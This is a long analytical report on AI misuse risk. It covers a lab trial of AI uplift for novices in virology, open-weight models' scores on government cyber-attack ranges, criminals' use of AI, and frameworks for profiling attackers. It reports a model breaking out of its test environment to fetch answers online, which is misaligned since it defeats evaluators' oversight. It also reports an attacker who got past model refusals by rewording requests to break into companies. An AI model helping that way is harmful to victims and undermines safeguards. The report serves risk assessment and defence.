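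Experts had taken four of the same tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On questions about solving problems in virology experiments, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and only ten novices, none with a scientific background, took the written questions. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, the subject closest to the trial's DNA task, with 32.5% against 25.3%.

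### How both findings can hold

The studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so the difference must come from the tasks and the people. The writer of an exam question has already put the problem in the right technical terms and supplied the relevant facts, whereas novices in the laboratory had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the chatbot's reply made sense.

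On the written molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice as much as novices using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model could have examined a photograph of their cells. But neither the amount of AI text nor the number of images predicted success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

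A real benefit can also be hard to detect when a task has several stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 30% chance of making the right plan and then a 10% chance of carrying it out by hand, so the chance of doing both is 3%. If AI doubles the chance of making the right plan, the chance of doing both rises to 6%. A written test of planning would show a rise from 30% to 60%, but a laboratory trial would need about 800 people in each group to reliably detect the rise from 3% to 6%.

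The results for individual tasks do not fit well with the way people often explain the trial, which is that AI improves the plan but manual skill limits the result, as in this example. Growing cells should need the most tacit knowledge, because it depends on cleanliness and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet it was the core task at which novices did best and at which AI seemed to help most. Assembling DNA begins with work that needs only a computer, and there the AI group did slightly worse.

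Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer a reason in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reread the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people as having asked for the right DNA pieces. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and a method that could work.

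The 12 successes are 21% of 56 people, but 41% of the 29 who had a workable plan. If all 60 people who asked for any materials had planned correctly and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Even with a workable plan, 17 people failed. In the chats, the models often gave wrong advice, so part of what looked like missing hand skill was bad information. Rodriguez and colleagues did not publish a similar recount for the internet group, so it is unclear how many people made the same mistakes without AI.

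### Novices or people with some training

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. They expect a better model to help people with some biology training long before it helps beginners, because trained people know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. By the time a trial shows that novices can do dangerous work, trained people may have been able to do it for years. Past attackers also had training. Graduates led the biological weapons work of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to an army biodefence scientist.

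One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could. Among 300 million Americans that is 300 people, but among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology it is 0.2. The biologists would pose the greater danger only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. That may well be true when novices have almost no chance, but it becomes less likely as AI improves their chances. The calculation assumes that intent is equally common in both groups, and nobody knows whether it is.

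Another reply is that a chatbot adds little for experts who can already do the dangerous work. It may help most the people between novices and experts, such as someone with a first degree in biology who is good at using AI and lacks one or two particular skills. Aum's example supports both sides, since its members had training but its biological attacks killed nobody, as far as is known.

The trial provides little evidence about this middle group. Half of the participants studied biology, and Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the benefit of AI varied with biology experience (P = 0.27). But everyone in the trial was close to a beginner at lab work, and the comparison covers only growing cells.

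Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that compares trained biologists with and without AI. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors writes in a post for METR that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success in original research is harder to define. Experts also differ more from one another, so two randomly drawn groups may be unequal. Researchers could avoid this problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, with half starting with AI. They would then have to find two equally hard tasks and make sure that doing the first did not help people do the second.

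The evidence on trained people is mixed. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio to test whether GPT-5 could make a standard laboratory procedure more efficient, and over several rounds of experiments the model introduced a new mechanism. There was no group working without AI, so the test measured the model's ideas rather than a person's ability. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory.

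### Newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues later reported in their recount that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the 2025 chats and cope much better with badly written questions. A 2026 trial could therefore show a larger benefit than the forecasters expected, at least on assembling DNA.

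Recent tests of the models themselves show that they still lack some of a biologist's judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents 20 sets of real laboratory records and asked them what experiment to run next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice could not supply such hints. However, the criteria come from what each laboratory decided, and another choice may sometimes have been as good.

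OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Most earlier tests used pictures and charts chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and unclear images common in ordinary laboratory work. Novices in a trial would often encounter both, so such tests may predict their results better than exams do.

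New models come out faster than trials like this one can be completed. According to a METR post, four leading models came out while the trial was running, and setting it up took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading set of biology test questions, and the post describes skilled staff as scarcer than money. The post proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide.

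That schedule suits closed models, because a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result. The author acknowledges that it does not work for irreversible releases, of which open weights are the clearest example. Testing the best closed models could still give a warning, but only if the results arrive before an open model catches up. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. By then, open models had probably matched most of the models the participants used.

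## Open models and hacking, 2026: test scores and what criminals use

Hacking is done on computers, so an AI model can do much of the work itself, whereas in a laboratory it can only advise. Hacking ability is also much quicker to test. The Active Site trial took more than a year to set up, but the British and American governments published hacking results for Kimi K3 one week after its release. In their tests, open models were several months behind closed ones. The evidence on whether criminals use these open models is much weaker.

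### The jump in April 2026

In AISI's short hacking tasks, a model has to break into a single isolated system or program. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

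Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It also completed expert-level short tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025.

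AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. That Mythos version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

AISI estimates the length of task, in hours of an expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The two new models exceeded that trend, but AISI could not measure precisely by how much because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks. It also did not know whether later models would keep up the faster pace.

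Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. The matching results suggest that Mythos Preview wasn't unique, but they are a poor reason to doubt the jump in hacking ability, since they mean that two companies made it at about the same time.

### Open models in July 2026

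In July AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models on hacking. It used The Last Ones and 70 short tasks. The short tasks ranged in difficulty from those for people with a technical background but little security experience (18 tasks) to those for specialists with at least ten years of security experience (eight tasks). For each open model, AISI looked for the older closed model with the most similar results.

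| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hacking models even when it was new, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the long attack must exceed seven months.

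CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. That agreement matters because CAISI used different tests.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. AISI also warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the April jump, because neither open model had yet had to match Mythos Preview.

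### What a test run costs

The open models were much cheaper to run. AISI calculated the cost of a full 100-million-token run on the range from the developers' advertised prices. It also compared costs on short tasks, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | One run of 100 million tokens | One short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
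| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The DeepSeek run cost an estimated one cent per million tokens. The price is probably this low because an agent rereads the record of its earlier work at every step, and hosts charge far less for text they have just processed. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy 71 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But repeating runs helps only if each one has some chance of finishing, and DeepSeek V4 Pro stalled well before the end. Longer runs might help more. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI study of seven models, found that each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. Nobody knows how far DeepSeek V4 Pro would get in a single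 $85 run, because AISI stopped every run at 100 million tokens.

Even the most expensive of these runs costs a small fraction of the $2,000 the archive volunteer had, so token prices are unlikely to delay an attack by someone using a hosted model. Whether the model can complete the attack matters more.

### Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published by the British and American governments on 23 July 2026, found that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and far worse than the leading American models. K3 was also the first open model to finish The Last Ones, though it did so in only one of ten attempts.

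| Model | Weights | Average step reached (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models in July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3's average is between those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which suggests a lag of three to five months. This lag does not exceed GLM-5.2's, but closed models had improved so quickly since April that a short lag now meant a difference of more than 11 steps.

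With one completion in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. If it is 10%, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. In a real network, however, an early failure might alert the victim and spoil later attempts.

K3 did worse at turning known software flaws into working attacks. The test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model scores higher the closer it gets to full control of the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never gained full control, while the American models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

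The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, might explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general coding. An American official, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot had chosen to spend little effort on hacking.

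### Why long attacks widen the gap

Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose that a model has the same chance, p, of getting through each of the 32 steps. Then:

chance of finishing = p³²

A model that succeeds at each step 93.1% of the time finishes about 10% of the time, which is K3's rate. A model that succeeds at each step 98.7% of the time finishes about 66% of the time, close to the rate of the leading models. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

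The steps are not equally hard. If K3 had a constant 93.1% chance of passing each step, it would have stopped around step 12 on average, but it reached step 17. So it passed the early steps more reliably than the formula assumes and failed more often later. This fits TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, which describes later steps as needing longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

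Long attacks also require skills that short tasks hardly test. The security company Irregular introduced *CyScenarioBench*, a set of realistic multi-stage attacks, because models that do well on single tasks often fail to put such tasks in the right order or to recover from their own mistakes. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it. Closed models began to solve some of the scenarios in early 2026.

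Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve a whole scenario, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole scenario. Irregular attributes the remaining gap mainly to poor reliability over long operations, and less to a lack of basic security knowledge. K3 still found no complete, confirmed attack in a harder set of tests that involve researching flaws in real software.

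A model cannot fit 100 million tokens in its context window, so the testing software condenses the record of earlier work during a long run. If the condensed record leaves out a password or a failed approach, the model may waste many steps later.

AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it plans badly over long periods. If planning is the problem, general improvements in AI agents could close the gap without further training in hacking.

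### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training, so it needs the same kind of server as K3. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to avoid advancing what open models can do.

Moonshot's cut to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a modest effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's in-house test of attacks on real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the cut solved 90.5%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%. The cut therefore removed less than a fifth of the improvement over K3, and anyone who wanted slightly more ability could download the DeepSeek model.

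These scores also suggest that Moonshot needed only about three months to add whatever K3 lacked in July, whether distillation or the company's priorities had caused the gap.

On 8 December AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new ranges with better security. The two models performed comparably, and AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open model to reach this level (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Faisal (2026) gives the individual results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

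| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with live antivirus; attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 completed, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 completed, average step 19 of 23 |
| Harder version; attacker starts outside, without a password | 1 of 10 completed | None completed, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Network with no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

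With so few attempts, K3.1 Pro's small lead means little, and the test could not have detected modest differences in either direction. The two releases were about four and a half months apart, or nearly five counting to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. Open models had reached the level of the spring's large jump after roughly the usual delay.

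By then, some leading closed models could get through the third network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every run they completed, but neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 found a way through.

Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per completed attack on the first network and $420 on the second. The real figures are probably higher, because a stuck model can keep using tokens until it reaches the limit of 200 million set in these tests.

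AISI tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it to customers, and it refused none of the tasks. AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards to test it, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3.1 Pro would therefore be more useful to a criminal, relative to Mythos 5, than their equal scores suggest. K3 had not refused any tasks either. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on software.

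### What the simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones is easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, which real attackers must first gain. Nobody watches for intruders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers built in a route to the goal. The joint assessment therefore concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it access and told it to attack.

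The December ranges are more realistic because they include antivirus software and one requires the attacker to break in from outside. They still have no human or automated defenders, no response to an intrusion and no cloud services.

AI defenders can make a large difference against AI attackers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents defending simulated networks against an AI attacker. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker reached every target when there was no defender and none against the best defence. On a military-style network, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%.

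Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or simulated networks, so they have a stake in this result. The experiment also gave every network an attentive defender, which many small companies lack. The Last Ones is probably more like those companies' networks than a bank's.

The same study tested a small model meant to run on a company's own machines. As an attacker, it reached none of the targets on one platform and one of 27 on another. As a defender, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 in several scenarios, but on the company network it locked itself out, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. These results are a reason not to apply K3's scores to models that fit on a home computer. A small model may answer security questions well and still be unable to carry out an attack.

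Other features of the tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. Constantin reports that K3 broke out of a test environment in August to find the answers online, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also saw agents fetch published solutions. AISI prevented this in its December tests by cutting the models off from the internet. But AISI thinks its July set-up slightly underestimated the open models, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, as a determined attacker would.

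### What criminals were using

Criminals may prefer other tools even when test scores show that an open model could help them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that members of criminal forums were interested in running open models themselves to avoid filters, account bans and monitoring, but few were happy with the results. A seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Forum members estimated that a good private set-up would cost $5,000 to $50,000, with 3 to 12 months of training.

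Check Point Research also cites a comparison by the makers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security tool. In it, commercial models reliably produced attack code that at least compiled, for about three cents per flaw, while code from models run locally through Ollama was "often broken".

The forum evidence may reflect the limits of old models more than the limits of self-hosting. The two models Check Point Research names, versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes, date from 2023. GLM-5.2 and K3 had not come out yet. Someone who tried a three-year-old model on a home computer and gave up might reach a different conclusion with a 2026 model on a rented server.

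Check Point Research acknowledges that forums are also a poor place to observe skilled criminals, who have little reason to discuss their work there. Its main example is VoidLink, advanced malware with more than 88,000 lines of code that one developer built in less than a week. Analysts first thought a team had written it, and learned otherwise only because the developer left working files exposed. The developer used a commercial AI coding tool, which fits the preference for commercial models, but this is a single case.

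Google's evidence supports the same conclusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, found that criminals struggled to develop their own models and relied on established ones. Sellers advertised a criminal toolkit called Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted AI, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including its own Gemini. Criminals also steal and resell the keys that give paying customers access to commercial models.

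The Xanthorox finding is strong because Google could trace the toolkit to accounts on its own service. But Google's evidence gives a one-sided picture of criminals in general, because Google can see people who misuse Gemini and has no comparable view of people who run open models privately.

Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums and chat channels, describes the opposite trend in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers January to June 2026. It collected more than 22 million posts about using AI for crime, and its analysts concluded that criminals were moving from shared services to private models on their own machines.

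The 22 million posts do not establish that criminals are moving to private machines. They include all criminal discussion and advertising of AI, and Flashpoint gives no figure for people who run models locally. Criminals who made the move would have less reason to post, so it would be hard to detect directly by monitoring forums. Advertisements are no better as evidence, since Xanthorox's sellers also claimed to offer a private model. Flashpoint also found that criminals were still selling AI tools on Telegram and working around the restrictions on commercial models. The company sells the kind of monitoring it recommends.

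The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Check Point Research also saw growing interest in self-hosting, and its observations ended in February, four months before Flashpoint's. Some criminals may have switched to open models during the spring, when those models were improving. Flashpoint's analysts may also have counted tools that run on a criminal's computer but send requests to a commercial model. The evidence for continued reliance on commercial models is better because it includes specific cases that investigators traced to their source.

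Skilled attackers may get more out of open models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), the newsletter writer Tom Uren argues that open models already speed up experts' work, although nobody can simply ask one to run a whole campaign. He points to security researchers who use open models to find software flaws. His argument is plausible because an expert can make up for what the tests show open models lack by choosing the next step, noticing mistakes and restarting a stalled attack. But Uren's examples involve researchers, so they show that experts can benefit, not that criminals already do.

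Uren also describes a much less skilled attacker, a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He often gave the models only vague instructions and left the technical work to them. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past all ten by rewording them. He was careless about hiding his identity, and investigators learned his name because he had edited his CV on a machine he was using for the attacks.

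This case helps explain why criminals had not rushed to open models. Commercial models were more capable and rarely refused requests. Their advantage may be shrinking, because Check Point Research found forum members complaining that companies were closing accounts and that simple ways around the filters no longer worked.

Uren thinks the same attacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a personal computer, but no test result supports this. In AISI's July comparison, GLM-5.2 was the open model that matched Opus 4.5 on the long attack, and CAISI ran it on data-centre chips. The claim is better supported for an attacker who uses a large open model through a hosting service.

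RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also concludes that people without training can now carry out some attacks. According to the paper, installing the software may still put off non-technical users, but this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can help. RAND also found that one model could build on a break-in begun by another. A novice with a weak open model might therefore get further on a system that someone else had already attacked and that its owner had not fully repaired.

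All the observations of criminals date from June 2026 or earlier, before Moonshot released K3 or K3.1 Pro. In the autumn, criminals could for the first time pay by the token for an open model that matched a leading closed model from June and refused nothing in AISI's tests.

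## Two 2026 proposals for judging who can use an open model

A criminal can pay a host to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a beginner with a gaming computer cannot run it at home. Reviewers of such a release therefore have to decide which users to worry about, and two 2026 proposals approach this differently. One describes each kind of attacker in detail before testing starts. The other rates a model by the most that a well-funded team could get out of it.

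### Six scales for describing an attacker

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing its concern as a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and at least three described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published no such policies.

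Developers also measure a model's help against different baselines. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could do using the tools available in 2021, so a new model can count as a large help even if people could already get the same help from an older one.

Zhang wants developers to replace the labels with a profile built from six scales.

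| Scale | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Basic, Intermediate, Advanced, Expert, Pioneer |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful subject | Uninformed, Aware, Educated, Skilled, Authoritative |
| Organisation | One to four people, up to 12, up to 30, up to 100, more |
| Infrastructure | Public resources, restricted access, own facilities, large-scale facilities |
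| Money | Under $1,000, up to $50,000, up to $1 million, up to $10 million, more |
| Time | Under a day, up to a week, up to a month, up to six months, longer |

On the technical scale, a Basic actor types prompts into existing apps. An Intermediate actor runs a private copy of a model and can choose a compressed version that fits the machine. An Advanced actor builds software around the model, such as an agent that uses other programs over many steps. An Expert changes the weights, for example by fine-tuning, and a Pioneer does things that nobody in the field had thought possible.

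The knowledge scale measures what the actor could do without AI. An Aware actor knows the main concepts and can follow instructions, an Educated one can plan an approach, and a Skilled one can carry it out and fix problems alone. The scale covers tacit know-how as well as book learning. Zhang keeps it separate from the technical scale because people often rank high on one and low on the other. A policy could use "expert" to mean a virologist who has never run a model or someone who fine-tunes models but knows no biology.

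Zhang based the money and time levels partly on past attacks. Nearly all of the 40 Western European terrorist plots in one study cost less than $50,000. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about a quarter took more than nine months to plan. Those attackers would have had time for the 25 weeks that the lone archive volunteer needed to get a model working.

### From scales to a profile

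A profile combines one level, or a range of levels, from each scale. Zhang's first example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 to spend, and has pursued the plan for months. Because this person already knows the subject, Zhang suggests recruiting participants with expertise and testing whether a model helps them with planning and logistics. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about such a person because its participants were beginners at laboratory work.

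The second example is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure and between $50,000 and $1 million. The group knows little about its targets and wants a quick payoff, so Zhang would test whether the model speeds up research on those targets. Labeling both examples "moderately capable" in a policy would hide the difference between them.

The examples also show how easy it is to get a profile wrong. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the Basic level, but codes the researcher as Intermediate. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, but Zhang gives it the level meant for actors who own and control theirs. An error of one level can matter a great deal, since running a compressed model at home requires at least the Intermediate level.

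Zhang proposes that developers publish their attacker profiles in advance and report with each model how its tests matched them. Outside auditors would check this, and a public registry would record the profiles before anyone knew the results, as medical researchers register trials. That would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient attacker afterwards. But the six scales allow 12,500 combinations, so a developer can test only a few, and Zhang leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

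### Rating a model by its worst case

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, sorts actors into four types. Ordinary users run models with ready-made tools. Skilled developers can do light fine-tuning on one machine. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

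A closed model's rating can take its safeguards into account, because the developer keeps control of them. Concordia AI and Z.AI rate an open model by what a well-resourced actor could make it do after fine-tuning. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers consider a score of 70 on a hacking test dangerous. A closed model that scores 65 with its safeguards on is below that threshold. An open model that scores 60 at release reaches it if outsiders could add ten points by fine-tuning.

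Concordia AI and Z.AI also want a safety margin because nobody can monitor an open model's users, but they do not say how large it should be. They cite evidence that the difference between a model with and without its safeguards grows with model size, so larger models probably need a larger margin.

Reviewers set the final rating by judgement rather than calculation. They weigh society's capacity to absorb harm against the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the places where people will use it. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release today and acceptable later, for example once suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders reliably.

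The rating puts the model in one of three zones. Developers may publish a green model's weights in full, should release a yellow one in stages or to approved users, and should hold back a red one. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped to write rules for its own business, which may be one reason they leave so much to judgement.

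The argument for assuming the worst is that a release is permanent, and a single capable team can alter the model and publish a version that ordinary users can download. A reviewer who considered only ordinary users would miss this risk, because none of them could have altered the model themselves.

### Kimi K3 on three dates

The table shows where the two methods disagree by applying them to Kimi K3 on three dates in 2026. It does this for two profiles, Zhang's criminal group and a beginner who has basic AI skills and the same $2,000 as the archive volunteer.

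| Date | Worst-case rating | Criminal group | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July: Moonshot offers K3 through its own services | Reviewers rate K3 as Moonshot runs it | Can use it, but Moonshot can close the account | Can use it on the same terms |
| 27 July: Moonshot publishes the weights | Reviewers rate K3 as a well-resourced actor could retrain it, with a lower danger threshold | Can run it privately on rented chips for about $11,000 a week | Cannot run it privately, but can choose among more hosts |
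| 4 November: Moonshot publishes the weights of K3.1 Pro | K3's rating should rise, because K3.1 Pro shows what more training can add | Has little reason to keep using K3 | Still cannot run K3 privately, but can pay for K3.1 Pro |

When Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, the worst-case rating became much stricter, while the beginner's position hardly changed. Moonshot had promised the weights in advance, so a reviewer using the worst-case method would have had to finish the stricter assessment before that day. The criminal group gained a good deal because it could now work without a host watching. It could afford the chips and had enough skill to run them. It also did not need anyone to remove safeguards, because K3 had not refused any of the hacking tasks that AISI set.

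By November, the worst-case method looked better for a different reason. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more training, solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test. Tests of K3 as released would have badly underestimated how capable a team with Moonshot's resources could make it within three months. The criminal group, with at most $1 million, probably could not have done the same.

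A reviewer who judges by the worst case and sets no limit on the attacker's budget could reject almost every release, because enough further training can turn any open model into a much better one. An attacker with a developer's money and staff might also be able to train a comparable model from scratch, in which case the release saves that attacker time and money but adds little new ability. OpenAI avoided this problem in its gpt-oss study by excluding adversaries who could train such a model themselves.

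### Choosing between typical and worst-case actors

A developer deciding whether to publish weights should start from the worst case, because it cannot reverse the decision later. It should also describe that worst case using one of Zhang's profiles, so that two developers could see whether they had assumed the same attacker. OpenAI's adversary would be an Expert with $1 million to $10 million, where Zhang places large-scale malicious fine-tuning. Without such limits, "well-resourced" is as vague as the policy labels Zhang criticises.

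Profiles are more useful for people who have to prepare for misuse. The worst-case method puts the dangerous date at or soon after release. That is right for a professional team, but it doesn't help a bank or a hospital judge when to expect attacks from less capable people. Comparing a profile's money, time and skill with what it takes to run a model gives a rough date when that kind of actor could use it.

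Zhang's levels are too coarse to give a precise date, though. The second money level runs from $1,000 to $50,000, so it covers both someone who can afford one gaming card and someone who can afford the roughly $29,000 of memory that a second-hand server needs to run K3.

An actor's profile also becomes outdated when other people do some of the actor's work. Zhang's organisation scale covers the people an actor works with, but not a stranger who uploads an uncensored, compressed copy of a model. Reviewers who rely on profiles therefore have to assess what each actor can download as well as what each can do, and repeat the assessment as new copies and tools appear.

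Concordia AI and Z.AI also recommend retesting after changes to a model's training, design, tools or form of release. Their list leaves out falling hardware prices and new compressed copies, which are among the changes most likely to matter to ordinary users.

### An index of biological tools

Neither proposal includes scores for real models. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already scored real tools in 2025 in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which covers specialised models that, for example, design proteins or predict how a virus may mutate. Zakaria (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to the planning and automation of experiments, and assessed 57 of the most advanced in depth. Each tool's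 overall score combined its maturity, its availability and the abilities that could help with misuse.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that someone should review them case by case. It recommended no immediate action for the other 29. Several of the red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus escape immunity.

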